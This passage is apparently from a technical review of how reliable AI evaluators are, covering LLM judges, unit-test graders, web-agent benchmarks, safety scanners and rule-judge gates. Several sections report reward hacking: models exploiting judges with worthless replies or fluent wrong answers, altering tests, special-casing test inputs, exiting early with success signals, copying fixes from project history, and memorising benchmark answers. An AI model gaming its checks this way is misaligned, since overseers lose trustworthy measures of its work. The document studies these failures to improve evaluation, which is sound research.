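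| Kind of judge | Models tested | Average false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose (Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 72B) | 5 | 1.2–6.2% |
| Trained to reason at length (DeepSeek distillations, 1.5B to 32B) | 4 | 1.6–12.3% |
| Specialised in mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B to 72B) | 3 | 12.0–23.7% |
| Generative, fine-tuned to check answers | 2 | 7.7% and 18.8% |
| Discriminative, fine-tuned to check answers | 2 | 0.1% and 0.4% |

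Larger judges generally did better, but size mattered less than specialisation. Of the two models with 72 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of the replies on average and Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0%. Even Qwen2.5-72B accepted 10.0% of the replies that imitated a system message, and one kind of reply that works is enough for a model in training to exploit the judge.

Newer judges can have the same narrow weakness. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), a later audit, tested two 2026 judges on one fixed reply of each of 14 kinds. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted one of these replies on 84.7% of the problems and almost never accepted the others, so its average acceptance rate across the 14 would be only about 6%. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 on at most 1.5% of the problems.

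Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative judges. They suggest that a worthless reply can steer a judge's written reasoning, and that a judge that writes no reasoning is harder to manipulate. But both discriminative judges in the probe belong to the xVerify family, so the low rates could also come from xVerify's training. Zhao and colleagues cut a judge's false-accept rate on replies without content to nearly zero by adding such replies to its training data.

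On tasks without a checkable answer, judges seem to work better when they write out their reasoning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against small judges based on Qwen3-1.7B and checked them independently with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. All the models eventually earned very high rewards in training. On gpt-oss-120b's scores, the models trained against judges without reasoning became very poor, while those trained against reasoning judges peaked higher and declined less. Discriminative judges may still be safer for comparing a short answer with a reference, but they are not safer in general.

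### The same judge on two datasets

Aggarwal and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three evaluators on two datasets. The answers in DeepscaleR are mostly numbers and simple expressions. The answers in the Principia Collection are equations, sets, matrices and other objects that can take many forms. The scores are averages over benchmarks with mathematical, multiple-choice and numerical answers.

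| Evaluator in training | Trained on DeepscaleR | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.31 | 13.31 |
| Math-Verify (rule) | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| general-verifier (small fine-tuned judge) | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong judge) | 30.45 | 31.80 |

The choice of evaluator made little difference on DeepscaleR. On Principia, training with the strong judge more than doubled the base model's score, while training with general-verifier lowered it. The model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 12.50 to 5.52 after training with the rule-based Math-Verify, and to 0.42 after training with general-verifier.

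The poor result is surprising because general-verifier had agreed with people on 82.74% of the hard cases in Principia VerifyBench. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect evaluator can seriously damage training. The published figures suggest a more specific reason, which is that general-verifier accepted seven times as many wrong answers as GPT-OSS-120B, and a model in training can exploit those errors. The figures are consistent with general-verifier accepting 14 wrong answers, rejecting 5 correct ones and giving no usable verdict in 10 cases. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 2 wrong answers and rejected 6 correct ones.

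It is unclear whether the model did exploit them, because reward hacking can't be told apart from ordinary confusion by a benchmark score. The comparison also favours the winning judge, GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the Principia problems and supplied their reference answers by majority vote. Its standard for a matching answer was therefore probably close to the one built into the data.

### Models that exploit unit tests

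Models also learn to exploit rule-based evaluators, and some of the clearest cases come from programming. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which developers take a public project and return its code to the state before a bug was fixed. The model tries to fix the bug and is rewarded based on hidden tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it. Known exploits include altering the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, and exiting the program early with a success signal.

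Other exploits involve finding an existing answer. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that, in early training and evaluation runs, models recovered fixes from a project's version history or copied the missing code from elsewhere on the machine. Its developers then deleted the history and the spare copies, and protected the test files from tampering.

A copied fix works, so tests that accept it are correct if the true label is whether the bug is gone, but they make a false accept if the true label is whether the model solved the problem. No test of the finished code could have avoided that false accept, because a copied fix can be identical to one the model worked out itself. To tell the two apart, the evaluator needs information about how the model produced the fix.

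*The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that cleaning up the environment in advance cannot remove every shortcut, since some depend on how the model chooses to look for information. In its experiments, an LLM, Qwen-Turbo, monitored the model's actions during training. The monitor addresses the missing information but can make its own mistakes.

Researchers can also search for a test suite's false accepts before any training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a system that looks for incorrect patches that pass, has an LLM write new tests to block them, and asks an LLM judge whether each new test would work. Running the code showed how unreliable the repairs were:

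- 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct patch.
- The judge was wrong in 30 of the 61 cases where it said that a test would block the bad patch and running the code could settle the matter.
- The judge reported seven exploitable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

The original tests had gaps, and the judge was unreliable at determining whether new tests closed them. Running each new test on both the correct patch and the bad one was more reliable.

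### Why static accuracy did not predict these results

Static accuracy averages over the replies in a test set, whereas a model in training exploits particular errors. Whether it finds one depends on how often it produces the reply and how often the evaluator accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine these into a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N\,p\,f,$$

where $N$ is the number of replies per training step, $p$ is the share of replies that follow a pattern before training, and $f$ is the judge's false-accept rate on that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of wrongly rewarded replies of that kind per step.

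To test the measure, they needed a model that sometimes wrote worthless replies, so they planted 14 kinds of worthless reply in the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the data, and they varied these shares between runs so that a pattern could be common in one run and rare in another. They then trained the model against seven judges. A worthless pattern spread in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest false-accept rate in only 6.

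Huang and colleagues were puzzled that their model hadn't exploited the untrained judge, and thought it might not have been strong enough. Lyu and colleagues helped explain the result by retesting both judges on particular replies instead of averaging over whole families. On one single-symbol reply, the false-accept rate was 13% for the untrained judge and 63% for the fine-tuned one. In the earlier probe, which averaged over several symbol-only replies, the rates were 24% and 30%. In new training runs on hard questions, the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three attempts and the untrained judge in one of three, even though the fine-tuned judge had higher static accuracy (97.9% against 93.3%).

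Lyu and colleagues also calculated how well each measure separated the patterns that spread from those that did not. The AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-accept rate alone and 0.379 for static accuracy, where 0.5 is chance. The last figure makes static accuracy look worse than it is, because static accuracy is a single number for each judge and cannot rank the patterns within a run. The comparison also covers only four judges. More usefully, the false-accept rate on specific patterns already predicted well which ones would spread, and knowing the model's habits improved the prediction.

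Difficulty mattered as well. Worthless replies spread only on hard questions, which the model had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of eight where a share $q$ of the replies pass, each passing reply receives an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This is 1.87 when 20% pass and 0.69 when 65% pass, so a false accept has a much stronger effect on the model when few honest attempts succeed. The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy questions, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation.

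The 0.1% pattern in the opening example would probably not have spread in these experiments. Its exposure would be 256 × 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.15, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 spread within the 300 steps of a main run. Before the researchers planted anything, only 19 of 174,760 replies matched any of the 14 kinds, and the model exploited nothing in the three runs without planted patterns. But each of those runs produced only 76,800 replies, while the model in Huang and colleagues' DeepscaleR run had written about 3.7 million by step 450. A rare pattern therefore had far more chances to earn a reward in the DeepscaleR run.

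Patching a single error offers limited protection. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern that had originally spread first. Another pattern spread instead, 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

### Errors that slow training and errors that ruin it

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect evaluator. The task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, so a program could always determine the true score. Training with the perfect evaluator raised the true score from about 20% to 90%.

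| Planted error | Effect on the true score |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at moderate rates | slower progress, similar final score |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | slower progress, similar final score |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | stops improving too early |
| Accepts any reply with a certain polite opening word | stops improving too early |
| Accepts any reply that names a certain programming language | falls almost to zero |

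A model can learn to avoid a false reject by writing its answers differently. Even when the evaluator rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and the other learned to fool the language detector. A false accept lets the model succeed without solving the problem. The false accept tied to an opening word did limited damage because the model still wrote ordinary solutions after that word. The one tied to a programming language led the model to write imitation code with invented results.

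This would explain why rules-only training was stable for Huang and colleagues, since the rules' errors in mathematics were mostly false rejects. But a rule with a loose numerical tolerance makes false accepts, which are the harmful type of error. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the tolerance to one side of the right answer, the evaluator made fewer false accepts at the start, but the final result was worse, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

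False rejects can delay training, and if an evaluator rejects every answer on a topic, the model learns nothing about it. Something similar may have limited the Math-Verify run on Principia.

These experiments also limit how far the 0.1% example generalizes. Rare patterns usually died out if they went with wrong answers and tended to spread if they went with correct ones. The task was simple and each evaluator had one planted fault, so real evaluators with many faults may behave less predictably.

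### Judges without a reference answer

A judge that has no reference answer can reward solutions that merely look right. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems against judges that received only the problem and the proposed solution. The table shows the results for the half-billion-parameter model under three judges from the same family. The AUROC is for distinguishing the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

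| Judge | AUROC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Model's accuracy, before → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

The accepted answers in these runs were mostly fluent solutions with a mistake. In one, the model worked out three numbers correctly (5, 8 and 28) and then gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. A list of known worthless replies would not catch this kind of exploit.

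This small model did not clearly improve even with a correct reward, so the 7B judge may not have caused its lack of improvement. A larger model (1.5 billion parameters) gained 5.4 points with a correct reward (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) but made no detectable gain with any judge.

Across 12 combinations of model and judge, a higher AUROC before training tended to go with less exploitation (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The combinations share models and judges, so the interval is probably too narrow. Wang measured AUROC on replies from the models about to be trained, which is a more relevant test than a general benchmark. Even so, two judges had nearly equal AUROC on the larger model's replies, and after training Llama-3.2-3B (0.697) accepted 91% of that model's wrong answers and Qwen3-0.6B (0.702) accepted 99%.

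## Audits of graders in use

Auditors have also rechecked graders that developers were already using to produce published scores. These audits examine the real grader, including its configuration mistakes, on attempts by the models those developers were comparing. But auditors seldom check a random sample, so their percentages are easy to misread.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a reported problem in one of 12 public Python projects. The fix has to pass hidden tests written for the original repair. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

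OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of those problems, which the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every flaw they flagged. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

- 49 had tests that demanded one particular implementation.
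- 26 had tests for features that the description did not mention.
- 7 had other faults.

For example, the tests for one problem import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another problem, the description covers only one of the three bugs that the original change fixed, but the tests check all three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, the 27.6% of the benchmark that o3, a strong model, kept failing. Flawed tests are one cause of such failures. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Since o3 consistently passed those, their tests accept at least one solution, but they may reject other correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. Tests that accept incomplete fixes make a problem look easy, so the audit would have missed most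 such tests.

Both percentages count problems, not fixes, so neither is a false-reject rate. Some models passed tests that OpenAI considered almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such problems, and for one of them its written reasoning included a required parameter that it recalled from the project's release notes. In a separate check, all the frontier models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Tests that reject valid solutions can therefore favor models that were trained on the answers. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible without such knowledge, a model that lacked it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

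### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the benchmark on a public dashboard. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

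An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two reviews then covered only those tasks. In one, AI agents ran tests and inspected the code before a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). The engineers formed their own view first but could then read the automated analysis, so the two reviews were not fully independent. Unlike the 59.4%, these percentages are shares of the whole benchmark, with all 445 unflagged tasks counted as sound.

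A task counts as "broken" if its tests reject correct solutions or check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The second fault was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The best reported score, 80.3%, corresponds to 587 passed tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so the top model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Lenient tests, correct guesses about unstated requirements or memorization of the original code might explain those passes.

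An independent audit had already found lenient tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, posted on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark, used Claude to examine 100 randomly chosen problems, including some that models pass. One problem requires that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Another has a test that requires a wrong answer, because the test came from a version of the project that still contained the bug. A commenter who audited the full set judged 15–24% of the problems unsolvable.

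OpenAI has a stake in these results, since flawed tests make its models' failures look less serious. But it also published evidence that its own model had memorised answers, and retracted its advice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June.

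### Official rules and LLM judges on web tasks

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the official graders of five web-agent benchmarks with 12 LLM judges. Agents built on four models attempted up to 351 tasks, such as buying products, posting on forums and updating office records. Six experts labelled the 1,302 recorded runs as successful or not. A second expert relabelled one model's runs on one benchmark and agreed with 89.3% of the original labels.

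| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |

These judges received a text version of the final page. None of the 12 reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures.

The published success rates and precision are enough to work out the error counts on three of the benchmarks:

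| Benchmark | Successful runs rejected: rules | Successful runs rejected: GPT-4o | Failed runs accepted: rules | Failed runs accepted: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 55 of 119 | 13 of 119 | 17 of 191 | 45 of 191 |
| VisualWebArena | 33 of 79 | 11 of 79 | 8 of 197 | 40 of 197 |
| WorkArena++ | 32 of 52 | 23 of 52 | 4 of 296 | 17 of 296 |

The rules and the judge each made 149 errors on these 934 runs. About four-fifths of the rules' errors were false rejects, while about two-thirds of the judge's were false accepts.

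In a typical false reject, the agent was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. It correctly named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the rule required the park's name alone. The judge's false accepts often came from relying on the agent's own account. One agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only put it in the shopping cart, and the judge described the purchase as complete.

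Lù and colleagues point out that the rules ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o on WebArena, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher. The GPT-4o judge also ranked Qwen2.5-VL higher. Both reversals are small, at three of 78 tasks for the rules and two for the judge.

### Audits that check only failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) rechecked runs that official graders had failed. On WebArena, 5 of 23 failed runs (21.7%) were actually successful. The 95% interval is about 7% to 44% because the sample is so small, but the share is similar in *AgentRewardBench*, where experts labeled 55 of 229 rejected runs (24%) as successful. Those 55 runs were 46% of all the successful ones.

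Some wrong "fails" come from broken tasks, which a better grader would not fix. On AssistantBench, whose tasks use the live web, broken tasks caused 5 of 23 failures, and none were attributed to the grader. The problems included dead search engines and pages that required visitors to prove they were human.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reviews every run that the grader marked as a failure and changes the verdict only if evidence beyond the agent's own claims shows that the agent met the requirements. It publishes both the original and corrected scores. Because the audit checks only failures, it cannot find runs that the grader wrongly passed, so it can only raise scores.

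In the WebArena counts above, the success rate across the four agents was 26.1% according to the rules and 38.4% according to the experts. Correcting all 55 false rejects but none of the 17 false accepts would raise the rules' figure to 43.9%, which is closer to the experts' figure but too high instead of too low.

*Back to Basics* (2026) reports a human audit that found eight tasks with a wrong check or an unnecessary required step, which shows the value of looking for both errors. One check passed an attempt to join a meeting without the passcode.

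Developers sometimes correct a benchmark before scoring their own product on it. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a web agent, changed some of WebArena's reference answers, including an order count from 24 to 21, and replaced the original grader with its own LLM-based method. It argues that this method is stricter on 176 tasks where an answer only had to contain a required phrase, and more tolerant on 45 that had required an exact match. The changes may be justified, but the score is not directly comparable with scores from the original grader. A developer also has more reason to look for benchmark mistakes that hurt its own agent than for ones that help it.

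### Newer judges on phones and desktops

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 phone-agent runs from six benchmarks and had two to four people label each run. On the AndroidWorld benchmark, the official rule-based checker agreed with the human labels on 94.6% of runs, compared with 88.8% to 92.2% for three LLM judges. The checker inspects the phone's state, so it can confirm that a setting changed without matching the wording of an answer.

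The checker leads the best judge by only five runs out of 205, too few to establish that it is better. The labels may also understate the checker's accuracy, because the labellers relied on screenshots, actions and the agent's reasoning, while the checker could read changes that never appeared on screen.

*AgentRewardBench* treats precision as the main measure of a judge, because accepting failed runs would corrupt training data. Wang and colleagues found that precision was a poor guide to a judge's ability to compare agents. Across 30 combinations of judging method and model, precision had a rank correlation of 0.00 with how well the judge ordered the agents, compared with 0.90 for F1. Precision ignores false rejects, and these can change the ranking.

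*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), the successor to *AgentRewardBench* by the same first author, asked people to write pairs of similar instructions and record themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Swapping the instructions within a pair matches each one with a competent recording of the wrong task. In one mismatch, the recording showed a logo with a pentagon where the instruction required a triangle.

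On the hardest 528 items, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with a coding tool that let it choose which screenshots to inspect. It accepted 71.8% of the valid recordings and rejected 90.0% of the mismatched ones, for an average of 80.9%. Qwen 3.6 27B, which received the whole recording at once, accepted more of the valid recordings (93.8%) but rejected fewer of the mismatched ones (61.5%).

The researchers chose the hard items by finding where three other models made mistakes, and both judges scored above 92% on the easier items. The study also has no rule-based grader or AI agent runs, so it doesn't show whether current judges are better than the official rules. Even the human recordings were hard to label. People made 850 recordings, each to satisfy a particular instruction, but the researchers did not use 327 of them as valid examples because they could not resolve reviewers' doubts. They still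 used all 850 in the mismatched pairings.

### Safety scanners

Security teams use scanners that send a model many attacks and report how often the attacks succeed. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) audited Garak, a popular open-source scanner in which 82% of the built-in evaluators are rule-based. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models and collected about 23,000 replies.

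First, a Grok-4.1 judge evaluated the same replies as Garak. The researchers flagged a category for a second check if the two disagreed on more than 5% of its replies. They flagged 22 of the 25 categories, and in six of these the evaluators disagreed on more than half of the replies. GPT-5.2 then judged the replies in the flagged categories without seeing the earlier verdicts, and the researchers treated its answers as the true labels. This procedure selects whole categories rather than individual doubtful replies, and mistakes that Garak and Grok both make do not trigger a second check.

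The table shows accuracy against GPT-5.2's labels, using Garak's category names:

| Attack category | Garak's evaluators | Grok-4.1 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Divergence | 37.0% | 100.0% |
| Topic | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| DAN | 65.7% | 92.3% |
| TAP | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Leak Replay | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Average of 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% |

The average weights every category equally, so the first three rows have a large effect. Without them, Garak's evaluators average 80.7% and Grok 88.2%, which cuts the gap from 17 points to less than 8. Reversing every verdict on Misleading would raise the score from 2% to 98%, so the rule there seems to measure nearly the opposite of what GPT-5.2 counted as a successful attack.

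Garak's evaluators were more accurate than Grok in four categories. Replacing 17 of the 22 evaluators with Grok gave 89.9% accuracy, slightly higher than replacing all of them. But the researchers chose which evaluators to replace using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so the small difference could be due to chance. Running Grok on every category added $5.25 to the cost of a scan.

Erez and colleagues also report that attack success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They calculate the range for a category from the share $a$ of replies on which Grok and GPT-5.2 agree:

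$$\text{attack success rate} \pm (1-a).$$

This range is a worst case, not a confidence interval, because the rate changes by the full amount only if every disagreement goes in the same direction. The stated maximum also doesn't match the accuracy table, where 59.5% agreement on Topic would give a range of about 40 points either way. The range is based on disagreement between two LLMs, and switching from Garak's own evaluators to Grok could change a rate much more, because Garak's evaluators and Grok disagreed on 97% of the replies to Misleading attacks.

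GPT-5.2's labels are open to dispute. The paper's first author labelled 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, only GPT-5.2 counted the attack as successful. GPT-5.2 and Grok may also share an interpretation of success that differs from the one in the rules, which would make Grok look more accurate. No evaluator exceeded 62.5% on Topic, which tests whether a model will engage with controversial subjects. Erez and colleagues suggest that when every evaluator does badly, the definition of success may be ambiguous and the attack may need to be rewritten or removed.

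## How a gate combines a rule and a judge

In the audit of web tasks, most of the official rules' errors were false rejects, while most of the GPT-4o judge's were false accepts. When two evaluators tend to err in opposite directions, a developer can try to combine the strengths of both. A gate has two settings: which items reach the judge, and which of the rule's verdicts the judge may change. Different settings give these five designs:

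| Design | Procedure | Items the judge reads | Changes it may make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue gate | Run the rule. If it fails the item, ask the judge and return the judge's verdict. | those the rule failed | fail → pass |
| Escalate-only gate with a confidence threshold | Run the rule. If it passes the item, ask the judge. Fail the item only if the judge objects with enough confidence. | those the rule passed | pass → fail |
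| Strictest verdict wins | Run both and return the more severe verdict. | all, except those that already have the most severe verdict | any verdict → a stricter one |
| Both must pass | Run both and pass the item only if both pass it. | those the rule passed | pass → fail |
| Judge decides, rule advises | Run the rule, show its verdict to the judge, and return the judge's verdict. | all | any |

Huang and colleagues used a rescue gate. Yang used "strictest verdict wins" in the first version of AgentTrust and an escalate-only gate in the second.

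If the only verdicts are pass and fail, "strictest verdict wins", "both must pass" and an escalate-only gate with a threshold of zero all give the same results. With more verdicts, the result depends on how they are ranked by severity. Yang ranks AgentTrust's four, from least to most severe, as allow, warn, review and block, so a "warn" from the rules and a "review" from the judge become "review".

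Yang also states as an invariant that the system never blocks a harmless action. The gate cannot enforce this, because a high-confidence verdict from the judge can change "allow" to "block", and the gate has no way to check whether the action is harmless. Yang's evidence is that the system blocked no harmless actions in testing. If the gate let the judge go no further than "review", the judge could never block an action by itself, but a person would have to handle every attack that only the judge caught.

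### The error rates of a gate

A gate's error rates depend on how the judge performs on the items it actually reads. Let $\text{FRR}_R$ and $\text{FAR}_R$ be the rule's false-reject and false-accept rates, and let $\text{FRR}_J$ and $\text{FAR}_J$ be the judge's rates on the items that reach it. A rescue gate rejects a correct answer only if both evaluators reject it, but a wrong answer has two chances to pass:

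$$\text{FRR}_{\text{rescue}} = \text{FRR}_R \times \text{FRR}_J$$

$$\text{FAR}_{\text{rescue}} = \text{FAR}_R + (1-\text{FAR}_R)\,\text{FAR}_J$$

An escalate-only gate is the mirror image. A dangerous action gets through only if both evaluators pass it, but a harmless one has two chances to be stopped:

$$\text{FAR}_{\text{escalate}} = \text{FAR}_R \times \text{FAR}_J$$

$$\text{FRR}_{\text{escalate}} = \text{FRR}_R + (1-\text{FRR}_R)\,\text{FRR}_J$$

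An objection below the confidence threshold counts as a pass in these formulas, so raising the threshold moves both rates back towards the rule's. The same formulas apply to a gate that requires both the rule and the judge to pass an input. If the judge decides and the rule only advises, the gate's error rates are the judge's, but a developer has to measure them with the rule's verdict in the judge's prompt, since the verdict may influence the judge.

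A gate that can change a rule's verdicts in only one direction can reduce only one kind of error. A rescue gate accepts at least as many wrong answers as its rule does, and an escalate-only gate stops at least as many harmless actions as its rule does. Yang's rules flagged 22.4% of the harmless unfamiliar actions, so an escalate-only gate built on them would flag at least that many, even with a perfect judge. This helps explain why such a gate scored about 78% on the unfamiliar collection, compared with about 85% for the judge alone.

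Overall accuracy still rises if more than half of the verdicts that the judge changes were wrong. For a rescue gate, this means that the judge's precision on rejected items must exceed 50%. The 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek judge that Huang and colleagues used in training had a precision of 76% on rejected MATH replies but only 52% on those from Skywork-OR1, where it would have rescued almost as many wrong answers as correct ones. If a false accept does three times as much harm as a false reject, the judge needs a precision above 75% to reduce total harm.

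The formulas can also be used to calculate the judge's error rate from the gate's. When Yang's first version used the strictest verdict, the share of harmless actions flagged rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. The judge must therefore have flagged about 7% of the harmless actions that the rules had passed, since (9.0% − 2.3%) / 97.7% = 6.9%.

### Why multiplying overall rates is wrong

Only if a rule and a judge fail independently can their overall error rates on a test set be multiplied to find how often both fail. Suppose each rejects 10% of 1,000 correct answers. If their errors are independent, a rescue gate, which rejects an answer only when both do, should reject 1%, or 10 answers. But if the judge rejects 60 of the 100 answers that the rule rejected and 40 of the other 900, the gate rejects 60.

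If the overall rates are $a$ and $b$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two evaluators' errors on correct answers, the share that both reject is

$$ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

If the rule and the judge each err 10% of the time, both will err in 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 2.8% if the errors have a correlation of 0.2. Some positive correlation is likely, because unusual notation and ambiguous questions can cause errors in both.

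*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts needed to check this for money-laundering detection. The first evaluator was a pair of statistical models rather than hand-written rules, and the second was the language model GPT-OSS-120B. Of 1,251 illicit transfers, the statistical models missed 540 (43.2%) and the language model missed 189 (15.1%). If their errors were independent, 6.5% of the transfers would get past both. In fact, 130 (10.4%) did, because the language model missed 24% of the transfers that the statistical models had missed, rather than 15.1%.

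A gate that flagged a transfer whenever either evaluator did would also have flagged 88% of the 2,502 legitimate transfers in the paper's sample, compared with 5% for the statistical models alone. The sample deliberately includes the legitimate transfers that looked most suspicious. In the full test set of about a million transfers, the statistical models flagged about 0.01% of the legitimate ones. The prompts may explain some of the language model's false alarms, since they did not say which transfer to judge. The counts imply that the language model caught 85% of the illicit transfers, but the paper elsewhere gives an average of 96.4% over five runs, so the counts are more useful as an example of the arithmetic than as a measure of the model.

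Two language models can share far more errors than this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared inexpensive decision models, which output probabilities for a fixed list of answers, with ordinary LLM judges on 5,003 human-labelled grading decisions. On the wrong decisions in which a model called Jev was most confident, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts matched its answer. If the errors had been independent, 50.3% would have matched.

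Rao and Callison-Burch then simulated sending Jev's uncertain decisions to an LLM judge. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, these combinations beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. Some of the shared errors may be faults in the labels or conventions that the human raters never wrote down. Hand-written rules may share fewer errors with an LLM judge because they work so differently, but a developer has to measure the overlap to know.

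### Gates that already know the answer

The best gate would send the judge exactly the items that the rule got wrong, but a gate in use has no true labels to identify them. A test can hide this problem by using the labels to choose items. Nitarach and colleagues tested a gate that consulted a language model on transfers the statistical models had not flagged, but only if those transfers were illicit, or were legitimate but looked suspicious. F1 rose from 68.1% to 87.3%.

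They then replaced the language model with a program that always answered "illicit", and F1 was again 87.3%. This happened because, according to the published counts, the gate sent on all 540 missed illicit transfers but only about 236 legitimate ones, having used the labels to leave out the rest. The language model had therefore contributed nothing beyond what a constant answer would. The same control would be worth running on any hybrid, since it needs no model calls and separates the judge's contribution from the gate's.

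### What happens when someone manipulates the judge

Suppose a rescue gate receives 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers of a familiar kind. The rates in this example are invented. The rule wrongly rejects 10% of the correct answers and wrongly accepts 2% of the wrong ones, so it sends the judge the 100 correct and 980 wrong answers it rejects. The judge wrongly rejects 20% of those correct answers and wrongly accepts 5% of those wrong ones.

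Now suppose the answering model learns a phrase that raises the judge's false-accept rate from 5% to 60%. Nothing else changes.

| | Rule alone | Rescue gate, ordinary answers | Rescue gate, manipulated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected (of 1,000) | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 1,000) | 20 | 69 | 608 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 95.6% | 68.6% |

The rule had correctly rejected all 588 of the wrong answers that the manipulated judge then accepted. Its precision gives no protection here, because the gate discards its verdict on every item that it hands over. The rescue formula can be rearranged to make this explicit:

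$$\text{FAR}_{\text{rescue}} = \text{FAR}_J + \text{FAR}_R\,(1-\text{FAR}_J).$$

The gate is therefore at least as easy to fool as the judge is on the items it reads.

A gate can restore some protection by sending fewer of the rule's rejections to the judge. If a reply contains no number or formula, the gate can make the rejection final, so that the judge sees only replies with an answer that the rule could not match. A lone bracket or the word "Solution" would then never reach the judge, but a fluent wrong answer still would.

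An escalate-only gate limits the damage from the same attack. If the text of a dangerous action persuades the judge to approve it, the gate still returns the rule's verdict, so the attack can't unblock anything the rule blocks. But an attacker who could reliably fool the judge would face only the rules, so the gate would be only as good as they are. Yang's rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous unfamiliar actions.

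### Confidence thresholds

A threshold lets a gate ignore the judge's less certain verdicts. This requires a confidence score, such as the probability that the model gives to its chosen verdict, and the score needs two separate properties:

- **Calibration** means that the score matches the chance of being right. Among verdicts with a confidence of 90%, about 90% should be correct.
- **Ranking** means that right verdicts tend to have higher scores than wrong ones.

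A judge that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold can't separate its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. If a judge's confidence is inflated but still higher for verdicts that are more likely to be correct, the developer can still set a usable threshold from labelled examples.

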